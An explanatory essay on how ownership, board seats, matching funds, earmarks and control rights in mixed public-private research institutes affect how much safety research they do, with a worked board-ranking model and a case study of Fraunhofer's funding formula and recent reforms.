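# How the Ownership and Boards of Research Institutes Affect What Safety Research Gets Done

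## Mixed research institutes and the ways they can be controlled

A mixed research institute is a research body that governments and companies fund, own or govern together. These institutes work on semiconductors, car exhaust, nuclear reactors and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Governments join to get research that companies would not pay for alone, and companies join to get results, trained people and test equipment for less than the full cost. Their interests only partly overlap, so the choice of projects depends on who has the power to make it. That power matters a good deal for research on the harm a technology can do, which may take many years, brings in little revenue and can embarrass the companies that help pay for it.

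Mixed research institutes take different legal forms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets rules for counting research and development (R&D) in its *Frascati Manual*. The manual's chapter *Institutional sectors and classifications for R&D statistics* (2015) defines a joint venture as a company, partnership or other body whose parties legally share control over what it does. Many other public-private partnerships are only contracts between two organisations and do not create a separate body.

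Statisticians sort research bodies into business, government, higher education and private non-profit, with no category for mixed institutes. They place a research joint venture in whichever sector it mainly serves. An institute that industry controls counts as business even if its members' subscriptions barely cover its costs. EARTO, the European association of research and technology organisations, wants national statistics offices to mark institutes of this kind separately. Until they do, the international tables will not show how much mixed institutes spend as a group or what they spend it on, and anyone who wants to know has to examine each institute individually.

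### Six points of influence

National accountants have to define control because they must decide which bodies belong to the state. The OECD defines control of a non-profit body as the ability to determine its general policy or programme, through the right to appoint its management or some other way of directing its decisions. *The Government Accounts*, the European Commission's chapter in the European Union's accounting rules, lists the rights that can confer this ability, from board appointments to the conditions on a loan. Accountants need one answer for each body, but understanding research choices requires more detail, since one party may own the laboratory while another holds most of the board seats and a third pays for most of the work. These parties can influence projects at six points: ownership, board seats, money, the selection of projects, the review and publication of results,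 and the power to close or sell the institute.

Ownership matters mainly through control rights, the power to decide what a contract or charter leaves open, such as which projects to start or stop. An owner who has given these rights away has little say. The OECD gives the example of a university that is commonly called public, but whose board can buy and sell assets, borrow money and even shut the university down without asking any government official. The OECD counts that university as private for statistical purposes. In a contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the site, a university, company or consortium makes the daily decisions, and the government keeps whatever powers the contract reserves for it.

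The European Commission treats the right to appoint or remove a majority of a body's board as enough to establish control. Smaller rights can matter as much. If the chief executive, chairperson and finance director effectively make policy, the power to appoint those three matters more than the power to fill the other seats. The same is true of appointments to a committee to which the board has delegated strategy. If a government names the first directors but not their successors, the Commission keeps the body in the public sector until the government's appointees are no longer a majority. On a member board, such as that of the American chip consortium SEMATECH, the voting seats belong to the organisations that pay dues. A ministry with a non-voting seat can attend and speak, so it can learn the members' plans early and object to them, but it cannot block them.

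The terms of an institute's funding affect what research it does. Base funding is public money for the institute as a whole, which lets the institute choose its own projects. In contract research, a client or competitive programme pays for and specifies the work, so much of the choice is made outside the institute. Matching funds are public money given in proportion to what private members or clients pay, so a company's decision to spend also steers public money. The public grant to Germany's Fraunhofer institutes partly follows contract income in this way. An earmark is a sum or spending target that a funder reserves for one purpose. The OECD accepts that the power to set the amount and allocation of funding can itself be a means of control, and it lets statisticians settle hard cases by looking for the largest funder. Under the Commission's stricter test, a body funded almost entirely by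 public money counts as publicly controlled only if the conditions on that money are tight enough to dictate its general policy. The Commission's test seems better for research, since a large grant without conditions may influence the choice of projects less than a small one with a detailed specification.

The board often does not pick the projects. A dozen busy directors cannot read every proposal, so the choice depends heavily on who drafts the shortlist and who scores it. A panel of production engineers will know about current problems on the factory floor, and its priorities will differ from those of a panel of epidemiologists. Some institutes have a sponsor firewall, a set of rules that keeps funders from choosing, overseeing or reviewing individual studies.

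A sponsor that had no part in choosing a study may still control whether its results are published. The OECD's *Concepts and definitions for identifying R&D* (2015) treats publication as the usual practice of research institutes but allows for restrictions on knowledge from contract work or collaborations. Restricting access to a new manufacturing method costs outsiders some money, but if only an institute's members can read a finding about a toxic gas, it protects only their workers.

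The last form of control is the power to close the institute, sell it or withdraw from it. Governments have sometimes kept a "golden share" in companies they privatised, which gives them special powers in stated circumstances. The European Commission disregards such powers when it decides who is in control, unless they influence current policy. In a research institute, they may usually have that influence. Even without a threat, a director whose main funder could withdraw in two years has a reason not to begin a ten-year study.

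### Horizon and safety are separate questions

Safety research aims to find, measure or reduce harm from a technology rather than improve its performance or cost. It does not include routine checks. The OECD makes this distinction in medicine, where it counts an ordinary autopsy to find the cause of death as medical care, but a special investigation of deaths to establish the side effects of a cancer treatment as research. Similarly, a project to invent a better gas alarm is safety research, but a factory's weekly test of its alarms is not.

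The research horizon is the expected time between starting a project and using its result. Safety research and commercial research both include projects with long and short horizons, although people often assume that safety work is inherently long-term and commercial work inherently short-term.

| | Result in use within a few years | Result in use after a decade or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Performance or cost** | A faster tool for making chips | A speculative new device that works on a different physical principle |
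| **Safety** | A guideline for detecting and stopping gas leaks in a factory | A study that follows workers for decades to see who falls ill |

An institute could spend its whole safety budget on leak guidelines and save lives, yet never learn whether twenty years of low exposure to a solvent causes cancer. It could also spend heavily on speculative devices and deserve its reputation for long-range thinking while doing no safety research. A rule that protects either safety research or long-range research therefore does not specifically protect the other.

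Official statistics do not directly record the time horizon of research. The closest substitute is their division of R&D into basic research (new knowledge with no particular use in view), applied research (new knowledge for a practical aim) and experimental development (new or better products and processes). To tell these apart, the OECD suggests asking how soon a project is likely to lead to usable results and how wide the range of possible uses is. It classes the search for quantum computation as basic research, for instance, but concedes that the categories can rarely be cleanly separated within one organisation. They are also an unreliable guide to time horizon. Research on worker illness has a practical aim from the start, so it looks like applied research, yet its main result may arrive later than those of many basic projects. Anyone who uses "basic" to mean "long-horizon" will therefore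 misclassify the safety research that takes longest.

### Why firms pay for too little safety knowledge

Suppose that ten factories use the same toxic gas, and that a $1 million study of how leaks start would save each factory $300,000 in accident costs. The study is worth doing because the ten would save $3 million in total. But a factory that paid for it alone would lose $700,000 while the other nine benefited for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Economists call such a benefit to others a spillover, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) uses the term "free-ride" for benefiting without paying.

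Kenneth Arrow, an economist then at the RAND Corporation, made this argument for research of every kind in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He expected private firms to underinvest in research for three reasons. First, research is risky, and no one can sell good insurance against its failure, because an insured researcher would have less reason to succeed. A large company can insure itself by running many small projects, but Arrow thought this an imperfect solution. Second, it is hard for a firm to collect the full profit from its research. His example is a metal that turns out, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. Every later user of the metal benefits, and so does an inventor who is prompted to test related metals, and no workable patent law could collect from them all. Third, a finding costs the same to produce whether one factory uses it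 or a thousand do. The best price for it, once it exists, is therefore close to zero, and at that price no one would have paid to produce it.

The knowledge is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free. Arrow concluded that underinvestment would be worst for basic research, whose results are used only in further research.

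Richard Nelson, another RAND economist, had reached a similar view in 1959 in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research". He argued that a firm with few product lines can use only a little of the findings of basic research, and that a firm under competitive pressure cannot wait long for results. Both points apply to safety research. A company that makes one chemical has little use for general knowledge about how lungs respond to particles, and studies of illness take decades, which is longer than most firms plan for.

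The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a review of American public support for computing research, acknowledges serious theoretical objections to subsidising research, but finds that the evidence on balance supports the presumption that markets alone would spend too little on it. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal pointed out that a firm needs research of its own to understand what others discover, so spillovers can raise its research spending as well as lower it. This effect probably helps safety research somewhat, since a company with its own toxicologists can make better use of other people's toxicology, but it hardly helps a company that has none.

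When each firm waits for the others to do research, a joint institute may help, depending on how its members fund it. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) summarises economists' models of this question, in which β, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of a rival's research spending that benefits a firm as if it had spent the money itself. If firms keep separate laboratories but agree on how much to spend, the agreement raises total research when β is high and lowers it when β is low. If they pool the work in a joint venture and set their contributions together to maximise their joint profit, the venture produces more useful research than any other arrangement in the models. If each firm in the venture decides its own contribution, it produces the least.

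Flamm and Wang warn that neither kind of joint venture in the models matches SEMATECH, which only part of the industry joined and which the government subsidised for its first eight years. The models also treat all research as a way to lower production costs, so they show when firms will pool work on performance but don't cover safety.

Apart from the problem of spillovers, a firm may avoid safety research because it could show that the firm's own product or process does harm. Such a finding can lead to redesign costs, compensation claims and new regulation, and a firm that has not done the research can truthfully say that it does not know of any harm. But a firm that expects the harm to come out anyway saves money by finding it early, for example before it builds more plants that use a harmful solvent. Customers may also pay extra for a safer product if they can see that it is safer. Reluctance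 should be strongest where illness takes years to appear and outsiders cannot easily trace it to its source, the case in the bottom right-hand cell of the table.

A shared institute can solve the waiting problem without solving this one, and may even make this one worse. If all ten factories use the suspect gas, all ten have the same reason to vote against the study, so it matters who else has a vote.

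Arrow thought that government, or some other agency free of profit-and-loss criteria, would have to finance research, and he wanted institutes funded by industry, government and philanthropy to play "an even livelier role". But he did not assume that public funders would be patient, and cited the view of his RAND colleague Charles Hitch that government, too, is biased against risky lines of invention. *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson, 2006) still held that universities and public laboratories are generally the better home for basic research, because they are more used to making findings public. But Nelson had come to think that market failure alone was a poor explanation of any institution. This objection has some force for mixed institutes. Firms' underspending on safety knowledge is a reason to set up an institute, but we can infer very little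 from it about what the institute will do once it has a board and a budget.

### Measuring what an institute does

An institute's portfolio is all of its projects, described by how much money or staff each kind of project receives. Showing that an owner or a board has changed the portfolio requires measuring it, and each of the usual measures is incomplete.

Budget shares are the most natural measure. The OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015) describes two ways to measure public research money. Surveying the bodies that do the research is accurate but slow, and those bodies cannot always say which policy goal a grant was meant to serve. Using government budgets is quicker and ties the money to goals such as health or the environment, but it relies on estimates of how much of a mixed budget line is really research, and it can count the same money twice as it passes from one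 agency to another. Budget figures also don't separate basic from applied work, so they give almost no information about the research's time horizon, and they exclude private money by design. In the OECD's example, a government institute with a total budget of 10 million, of which 3 million is outside contract research, is counted at 7 million, which leaves out the money for work that clients specify.

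Safety's share of an institute's budget can be misleading even when the figure is accurate. If the share falls from 10 to 8 per cent while the budget doubles, the institute spends 60 per cent more on safety than before. Both the share and the amount spent are useful to know.

Project counts are easy to get from annual reports, but they give a two-page guideline the same weight as a twenty-year study. They also overstate how much of an institute's work is short-term. If an institute spends half its money each year on ten new one-year projects and the other half on a single ten-year study, after a decade it will have done a hundred short projects and one long one. Long-term work then makes up about 1 per cent of its projects but 50 per cent of its spending.

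Publications show what research reached the public, which is much of the purpose of safety research. However, they appear years after the decision to fund the work, and counting them underrepresents contract research, internal reports and guidelines. The OECD observes that researchers usually publish basic research, while firms may keep the results of applied research secret, so a count of papers will make an institute look more long-range than its spending is. A more serious problem is that a sponsor who blocks publication also removes the study from the count, so a low number of safety papers may mean that the institute did little safety research or that it did some and kept it secret. None of these measures can detect a study that nobody proposed because everyone knew the board would reject it.

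## A simple model of how a board ranks projects

An example with invented figures helps separate the influence of money from the influence of votes. Suppose a board of companies is considering three projects, each costing 10 (say, $10 million). Project A would develop a better tool for the members' factories. Project B would protect workers from a known hazard. Project C is long-range safety science, such as a study that follows workers for decades. Each project has a combined benefit b to the board's members and a benefit s to outsiders, such as workers, neighbours and non-member firms.

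| Project | b | s | Members' gain if they pay 10 | Members' gain if they pay 5 | Score with w = 0.3 | Score with w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: better tool | 30 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 33 | 36 |
| B: worker protection | 8 | 40 | −2 | 3 | 20 | 32 |
| C: long-range safety science | 4 | 60 | −6 | −1 | 22 | 40 |

All three projects are worth more than they cost. If everyone's benefits counted equally, C would come first with 64, then B with 48 and A with 40.

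### What matching funds change

Members who pay the full cost fund only A, the only project worth more than 10 to them. If the government pays half, each project costs them 5, so B becomes worth funding too, with a gain of 3. C would still lose them 1, and they would want it only if the government paid more than 60 per cent. The ranking stays A, B, C because the government's share lowers the cost of each project by the same amount.

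The match raises outsiders' benefits from 10 to 50 and costs the government 10. But half of that money goes to the tool, which the members would have paid for anyway.

### What votes and earmarks change

Now suppose the board scores each project as b + w·s, where w is the weight it gives to outsiders. At w = 0 only members count, and at w = 1 outsiders count as much as members. C overtakes B once w passes 0.2, and it overtakes A once w passes 0.52, because 4 + 60w is then greater than 30 + 10w.

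The weight needed for C to be funded depends on the board's budget. At w = 0.1, C scores 10, which equals its cost, so a board with plenty of money would fund it. A board that can afford only one project will not choose C until w reaches 0.52.

The weight w depends on the voting rule as well as on who holds the seats. Suppose that directors score the projects and the board averages the scores. If company directors count only b and public directors count b and s equally, w is the public directors' share of the seats, and they need 52 per cent of the seats to put C first. If public directors count only s, they need about 34 per cent. Under majority voting, if the companies vote as a bloc, a 34 per cent minority does not change the ranking. A non-voting director can add weight only by persuading others.

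An earmark moves a project up the list without changing the directors' views, but its wording matters. If a funder reserves 10 for safety research and lets the members choose the project, they will pick B, which is worth 8 to them, over C, which is worth 4. To get C, the funder has to ask for long-range safety research. An earmark can also be too small to have any effect. A board with matching funds and a budget of 20 would already do A and B, so reserving 10 for safety would not change its portfolio.

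In this example, then, matching money changes how much the institute does, while votes and earmarks change what comes first. That result needs several assumptions:

- **The match rate is the same for every project.** If the government paid 95 per cent of the cost of long-range safety work and half of everything else, C would return 8 for each unit of the members' own money and A only 6. A board that ranked projects by that return would put C first.
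- **The projects cost the same.** A project that costs 30 and brings members 45 gains them 15, less than A does. With a half match it gains them 30 and A only 25, so a uniform match can reorder projects when the board ranks them by total gain. It cannot do so when the board ranks them by benefit per unit of cost.
- **The members stay.** If the institute could afford one project and outsiders' weight made it C, the members would pay 5 for a benefit of 4 and would do better to leave. If it did C and A together, they would pay 10 for a benefit of 34. Tool research that members want can therefore keep them paying for safety research that they don't.
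- **The directors agree about b and s**, and act as one body.

The figures for b are also discounted for waiting time. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a benefit of 27 that arrives in twenty years is worth about 4 today. So C may rank last for members because its benefit goes mostly to other people, or because their own share comes late. More public directors would help with the first problem, but a company that planned further ahead would raise C's b even with no outsiders on the board.

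### Who decides after the vote

The example ends with the board's decision, but much of what an institute does depends on choices that the project plan doesn't cover. Economists' theories of control rights deal with these choices.

In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Hart, Shleifer and Vishny asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a contractor, with prisons as their main case. In their model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which does some harm to quality, or into improving quality, and no contract can specify either in advance. Suppose an extra hour of cutting costs takes effort that the manager values at 1, saves 3 and does 2.5 worth of harm to quality. A private owner-manager keeps the 3 and goes ahead, although the saving exceeds the harm by only 0.5, which is less than the value of the effort. A public manager needs approval from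 the government, which counts the harm. The two would bargain over the remaining 0.5, so the manager would get too little to make the effort worthwhile.

An hour that improves quality by 2.5 works out the other way. The private owner has to sell the improvement to the government and gets half its value, 1.25, which is worth the effort. The public manager gets less than half, because the government could replace the manager and keep part of the idea. If the manager's share is 30 per cent, the manager gets only 0.75 and doesn't make the improvement.

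Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision is always cheaper but that its quality may be higher or lower. The case for public ownership is strong where cost-cutting does a lot of damage, provided that quality improvements are unimportant or public managers have nearly as much reason to make them. Competition strengthens the case for private provision when customers can judge quality and go elsewhere. Clients probably can't do this for much safety research, since they may not find out for years that a laboratory stopped following up odd results.

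Shleifer, one of the three, takes a stronger position in *State versus Private Ownership*. He argues that private ownership is generally better where innovation and cost control matter, and that contracts and regulation can deal with many of the social goals that private firms neglect. This is convincing for a standard smoke alarm test, which a contract can describe completely, but less so for a study whose most useful finding may be something the client never thought to ask about. Privatised safety laboratories offer a way to test this disagreement.

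Researchers also disagree about why public managers have weak incentives. Hart and colleagues assume that public managers are easier to replace than private ones. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* traces the weakness to the managers' lack of control rights and to softer budgets, meaning that the government is more likely to cover a shortfall. Softer budgets are bad for cost control but may be good for a twenty-year study.

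The scientists also have preferences. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) compares a university, where scientists choose their own approach, with a firm, where a manager chooses it for them. Scientists value the freedom and accept lower pay to have it. The manager's direction makes a difference only when the scientists would rather do something else. It then raises the chance of success by p, but the firm must pay them z more to do the unwelcome work. Direction is therefore worth paying for only if p times the value of completing the stage exceeds z.

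That value is high near the end of a line of research and low at the start. In their example, a drug worth $10 billion needs ten successful stages. At the last stage, scientists' pay hardly matters and the firm should keep everyone on the task. At the first stage, the other nine may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, so success at that stage is worth only about $10 million. It may then be better to hire academics at $100,000 a year than company scientists at $200,000, even if some of the academics work on something else. A research programme with enough stages is never viable if a firm has to run every stage.

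Their result on competing projects is closest to a board's problem. A firm owns an idea that could lead to an applied project two stages from a payoff or a more basic one five stages away. The basic project may be worth more than the applied one if scientists earn academic pay, yet lose money if they earn company pay. In that case, the firm puts all its scientists on the applied project, whereas academics choosing for themselves would make some progress on both.

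This gives an institute a reason to let its scientists control part of its base funding. But that protects long-horizon work only when scientists like the work, regardless of its value for safety. Researchers may well prefer a speculative device to twenty years of collecting health records. Long-range safety science also often doesn't lead to a drug, so a firm may never want to take it over.

### Who should own the institute

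In the theory of private firms, the party whose investment matters most should usually be the owner. Besley and Ghatak (2001), in *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, found that the party that values a public good most should own it instead, even if another party does all the investing. A public good is one that everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped produce it.

They give the example of a school. The government can improve it at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity that has money but cannot do the work itself. If the government owns the school, the charity knows that the government will keep the improvement going once it has made it, so the charity pays nothing. The government will not spend 2 to gain 1, so it doesn't make the improvement. If the charity owns the school, neither side benefits until they agree to continue. They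 split the total of 6 equally, so the government makes the improvement because it gets 3 for spending 2. The argument works only if the charity cannot hand the school back afterwards.

For project C, worth 60 to outsiders and 4 to members, this points to ownership by a government or a foundation acting for the outsiders, even if the companies have all the laboratories. Three of Besley and Ghatak's extensions qualify this conclusion for mixed institutes. When part of the benefit is private, for instance because only members see the results, the case for ownership by the investor is stronger. When the two sides disagree about how to design the project, ownership by the side that cares more may discourage the other so much that this arrangement is no longer best. Joint ownership, under which nothing goes ahead unless both agree, can be better than sole ownership by either side if the side that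 cares less makes the more important investment. That side could be a company that holds the only records of its workers' exposure to a chemical.

### What gets measured

Directors and staff also respond to how others judge them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. Measurement contains random error, so a higher α exposes the worker to more risk, which costs ½rα²σ², where r is the worker's risk aversion and σ² is the variance of the error. If a task cannot be measured at all, σ² is in effect infinite and the best α for it is zero. But if the worker has limited attention, any reward for the measurable task draws attention away from the unmeasurable one.

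Their example is teachers' pay. Bonuses for test scores may lead teachers to spend more time on basic skills and less on curiosity and clear writing, so a fixed salary may be better, even though the scores measure those basic skills well. An employer can also split the work, giving the measurable tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another on a fixed wage.

A research institute has the same problem. Contract income, patents and members' satisfaction with a new tool show up within a year or two, while the value of a long safety study does not. A director whose bonus depends on contract income will tend to neglect the study even if the board ranked it first. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy would be a separate safety unit with its own staff and a budget that does not depend on the income it brings in.

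### Cooperation and spillovers

So far b has been a single figure for all members. It depends partly on the spillover coefficient β. In the models that Flamm and Wang summarise, agreeing on research budgets raises research when β is high and lowers it when β is low.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out where the change comes for two competing firms. Each firm's unit cost falls by the amount of its own research plus β times its rival's. One firm's research has two effects on the other: it makes the other a cheaper producer, through the spillover, and it takes sales from it. The net effect on the rival's output is proportional to 2β − 1, which is negative below β = 0.5 and positive above it. Firms that set their research budgets together take this effect into account, so they do less research than independent rivals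 when β is under 0.5 and more when it is over 0.5. Even then they do less than would be best for society.

Spending is a poor measure of how much research firms get, because cooperation also removes duplication. If N firms would each have run the same project at a cost of S, and instead pay for it once together, their total spending falls by (N − 1)S and they all still get the result. So Flamm and Wang's tentative finding that SEMATECH somewhat reduced its members' research spending does not show that the members got less research. Flamm and Wang also point out that matching funds can push β above 1, since each dollar from a rival then funds more than a dollar of shared research.

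Some evidence supports the theory. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara compared firms' patents before, during and after they took part in Japanese government-sponsored consortia. The consortia did better where potential spillovers among members were larger, and somewhat worse where members competed more directly in the market. They appeared to work best on basic research. That is encouraging for long-horizon work, but we can learn very little about safety from patent counts.

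Knowledge about gas leaks probably has a high β and takes few sales from anyone, so firms that cooperate should do more of that research. But β covers only benefits to other firms. Cooperation helps the members collect all of B's 8, but they still don't count the 40 that goes to outsiders.

### Where the models mislead

The most doubtful figure in the example is the low b for safety work. Members may fear lawsuits or regulation, which would give them a selfish reason to value this work. Suppose courts would make them pay a quarter of any harm that the research could prevent. B is then worth 8 + 10 = 18 to them and C is worth 4 + 15 = 19, so they would fund both without any public money. Expected liability has the same effect in the model as the weight w. Some firms may also care directly about the outcome, and Besley and Ghatak note that their argument covers companies that care about local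 education or the environment.

Liability can also make members oppose research. If study C might show that the members' own process had been making people ill, its value to them could fall from 4 to, say, −16. They would then vote against the study even if it were free, so no match would persuade them. The weight C needs to overtake A would rise from 0.52 to 0.92.

The two columns of figures also make the benefits look much more certain than they are. Members can estimate the value of a better tool from their own production costs, while s for a long safety study is a guess about illnesses that nobody has yet counted. A cautious board may discount the less certain number, which has the same effect as lowering w. If the staff expect C to lose and never write a proposal for it, the board can't choose it, however high w is.

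## Public money that follows contract income: Fraunhofer

The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, founded in 1949, is Germany's largest organisation for applied research. It is a non-profit association with 75 institutes and more than 30,000 staff, who work on subjects such as lasers, batteries and factory software. Companies and ministries pay the institutes for specific projects, and the federal and state governments add base funding. Fraunhofer allocates much of this base funding according to how much each institute earns from industry, so the base funding works partly like matching funds.

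Fraunhofer's income comes from base funding, public projects and industry, but not in the equal thirds people usually describe. In 2025 it spent about €3.2 billion on what it calls contract research, which includes work done with base funding. According to Fraunhofer's *Finances*, industry provided €966 million, or 31 per cent of the operating budget, including €198 million in licence fees. Public projects brought in €1,254 million, about 40 per cent, which leaves about 29 per cent for base funding. The federal government pays nine-tenths of the base funding and the states pay the rest.

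### How the rule came about

The federal cabinet approved the model in 1973, and it took effect in 1975. Until then Fraunhofer had a poor reputation. It was seen as a *Lumpensammler* (rag-and-bone man) because it took in whatever institutes and contracts came along, according to Hohn's *Forschungspolitik als Ordnungspolitik* (1989). That history draws on Fraunhofer's audited accounts and on interviews.

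The research ministry wanted applied researchers to work on the problems of industry and government instead of problems they had picked themselves. Contract clients already define the aim of the work and watch the spending, so the ministry decided to match each mark Fraunhofer earned from contracts with a mark of base funding.

Some institutes resisted. Fraunhofer's chronicle describes intense debates over the first draft in 1972, then conflicts with institutes that feared for their autonomy as the central office grew. According to Hohn, the ministry also replaced the members of the executive board and of the Senate, Fraunhofer's supervisory body, between 1973 and 1975.

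Defence research's share of Fraunhofer's budget fell in the same years. Fraunhofer puts it at over 50 per cent in the late 1960s and nearer a quarter in 1975. Hohn's figures fall more slowly, from about two-thirds in 1969 (almost 40 million of 60.4 million marks) to 38 per cent in 1974 and 13 per cent in 1984. The two series probably count different things, since a drop from 38 per cent to a quarter in one year is hard to believe. In 2025 separately funded defence research cost €162 million, under 5 per cent of Fraunhofer's total spending.

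Hohn doesn't think the reform alone created Fraunhofer's success. In the 1960s the institutes needed contracts to fund their own research, but without that research they had little expertise to sell. Defence money got them out of this circle, and civil contracts had begun to grow before the reform. The new rule then made contract income grow much faster, and income from industry and government contracts rose from about 64 million marks in the mid-1970s to 251 million in the mid-1980s. If Hohn is right, an institute needs some money that doesn't depend on contracts before it has anything to sell.

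The Science Council, which advises the German governments on research, evaluated Fraunhofer in 1965 and again in 1975. According to Fraunhofer's chronicle, the 1965 evaluation had far more influence. This is unsurprising, because by 1975 the cabinet had already decided how Fraunhofer would be funded.

### What another euro from industry is worth

The rule that a single institute faces is more detailed than the original one-to-one match. Two Fraunhofer managers, Klingner and Behlau, in *Bridging the Gap Between Science and Industry*, set it out in 2012. Fraunhofer distributed 65 per cent of its base funding by a formula that gave each institute:

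- a fixed €0.6 million;
- 12 per cent of its budget;
- 15 per cent of its income from the European Commission;
- a share of its industry income, at a rate of 10 per cent while that income is below a quarter of the budget, 40 per cent between 25 and 55 per cent of the budget, and 10 per cent again above that.

The last part makes sense only if each rate applies just to the income inside its band, as with income tax. If the rate applied to all of an institute's industry income, the institute would lose three-quarters of this money when it passed the 55 per cent mark.

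An institute with a budget of €20 million and no European income gets €0.6 million plus €2.4 million regardless of what it earns from industry. The rest depends on its contracts. The budget stays at €20 million throughout the table, so each extra euro from industry replaces a euro from another source.

| Industry income | Share of budget | Base funding from the formula | Added by the next €1 from industry |
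|---|---|---|---|
| €4 million | 20% | €3.4 million | 10 cents |
| €8 million | 40% | €4.7 million | 40 cents |
| €12 million | 60% | €6.0 million | 10 cents |

Inside the favoured band, each additional euro from industry brings 40 cents of base funding, each additional euro from the European Commission brings 15 cents, and additional money from a German ministry brings none. A director choosing between a €1 million industry contract for a better machine tool and a €1 million ministry project on machine safety would get €400,000 more base funding by choosing the tool.

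The gap remains if the new project makes the budget bigger. Each extra euro on the budget adds 12 cents through the second part of the formula. It also takes away 7.5 cents by raising the point at which the 40 per cent rate begins, so that another 25 cents of industry income earns 10 per cent instead of 40. A euro from industry then brings 44.5 cents, and a euro from the ministry 4.5 cents. This preference for industry seems stronger than in the original model, which matched income from contract research one-to-one, whether the work was for government or for companies.

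The formula also limits the incentive to seek industry contracts. An institute that earns more than 55 per cent of its budget from companies gains little from more contracts, and one far below 25 per cent gains little until it reaches that level. Klingner and Behlau considered an industry share of 30 to 50 per cent ideal, with 25 to 45 per cent from public projects. For the institute in the middle row, €3 million of the €4.7 million does not depend directly on industry income.

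Fraunhofer used the remaining 35 per cent of its base funding for internal research competitions (15 per cent), equipment (10 per cent) and purposes that the executive board chose (10 per cent), such as rescuing institutes in trouble. The percentages may have changed since 2012. According to Fraunhofer's *Monitoringbericht 2025* (2025), a yearly report to its public funders, most base funding still depends on an institute's success, and industry income is the most important factor.

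### Who chooses the topics

Fraunhofer's members elect the Senate at their annual assembly. According to the OECD, 26 senators from science, industry and the public sector supervise and advise the executive board. The five-member executive board sets research priorities for the whole organisation and oversees the budget. Each institute has a director, normally also a university professor, and an advisory board of outsiders.

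Most topics begin in the institutes. Klingner and Behlau explain that each institute writes its own strategy, because only its staff have daily contact with customers and other scientists in the field. The institute then discusses it with outside experts, who can make recommendations. Related institutes meet in groups to coordinate their plans but have no power over one another.

The executive board can attract work to a topic by funding it. Every two to four years Fraunhofer picks strategic topics by asking whether a field is research-intensive, whether the results are likely to succeed in the market, and whether Fraunhofer has the resources to lead. None of these criteria concerns harm. The board also runs the internal competitions, but it can fund only what institutes propose.

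Clients and ministries have more direct power. A company that pays for a contract specifies the work, and a ministry that launches a programme decides what the applicants must study. Once a ministry has accepted a proposal, the researchers cannot move the money to another topic, even if their findings suggest a better one. Base funding has no such conditions. The federal government's base and project funding together paid for roughly half of Fraunhofer's core research in 2025, but the government could choose topics only with the project half.

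The Senate and the advisory boards have to influence research through appointments and persuasion. In 2024 the Senate elected Constantin Häfner, a laser physicist who had led an expert commission on laser fusion, as the board member for research. Such an appointment can shift attention towards a field for years, but it doesn't commit any institute to a project.

The central office intervenes over money more readily than over subject matter. An institute that cannot balance its budget has to shrink, and the board can ask experts from elsewhere in Fraunhofer to take over some of the institute's management. Klingner and Behlau describe no similar response to an institute that neglects a hazard in its field.

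### The reforms after 2023

Reimund Neugebauer, Fraunhofer's president, left in 2023 after federal auditors had criticised the executive board's spending. Holger Hanselka, a mechanical engineer who had run the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, succeeded him. In January 2025, new statutes made the executive board a collegial body for the first time, so its members share responsibility for decisions.

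The new leadership also wrote an organisation-wide strategy to return Fraunhofer to its core task of working with companies. Fraunhofer's annual report for 2025 lists nine goals, including working within the Fraunhofer model, strengthening firms of all sizes, and thinking like entrepreneurs. None is about making technology safer. The institutes keep their own strategies but have to fit them to these goals, which now also structure advisory board meetings.

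In 2025 Fraunhofer introduced indicators of whether each institute can survive under the model. It judges an institute's current viability by its finances, its medium-term viability by the balance of its income sources, and its long-term viability by its capacity to innovate, including its scientific profile. The last indicator may help long-term research if headquarters takes it seriously when an institute's contracts are falling. But the reforms as a whole tie the institutes more closely to industry. Fraunhofer aimed for 33 per cent industry income by 2025 and reached 31 per cent.

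### What the evaluations measured

The best-known outside evidence on Fraunhofer comes from *Do Companies Benefit from Public Research Organizations?*, in which Comin, Licht and colleagues (2019) used Fraunhofer's confidential project records to study its client firms. They found that working with Fraunhofer led to 18 per cent more growth in sales and 12 per cent more growth in productivity over 15 years. Firms that came back often gained more. They also estimated that doubling Fraunhofer's income from industry, an extra €0.68 billion at the time, would raise productivity in the German economy by 0.55 per cent.

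The OECD notes that larger and more research-intensive firms are more likely to hire Fraunhofer, so any estimate of Fraunhofer's effect has to separate it from the advantages those firms already had. Torben Schubert, one of Comin's co-authors, also worked at Fraunhofer's institute for innovation research. Neither point is a reason to dismiss the study, but an effect this large deserves some caution.

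Projects that created new technology helped firms more than projects that applied existing technology. This supports base funding, since an institute can offer a new technology only if it has already done the early research. The study measures only what clients gain (b in the earlier example), so it cannot show whether Fraunhofer's research made workers or neighbours safer.

Fraunhofer's review of its own research programmes has the same limit. It covered several thousand projects, some as much as 22 years old, that had cost nearly €2 billion in total. One part compared six research organisations abroad with a hypothetical Fraunhofer made up only of these internal projects. The hypothetical Fraunhofer ranked second in field-adjusted citations per paper, in patents and in new companies per thousand staff.

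Another part covered advance research that several institutes did together between 2000 and 2021. For each funded research group, the evaluators used data on other groups to construct a hypothetical twin that had received no money, then compared their industry income. Overall, each euro of internal funding brought in four euros from industry within five years, though some groups showed no effect or did worse than their twin.

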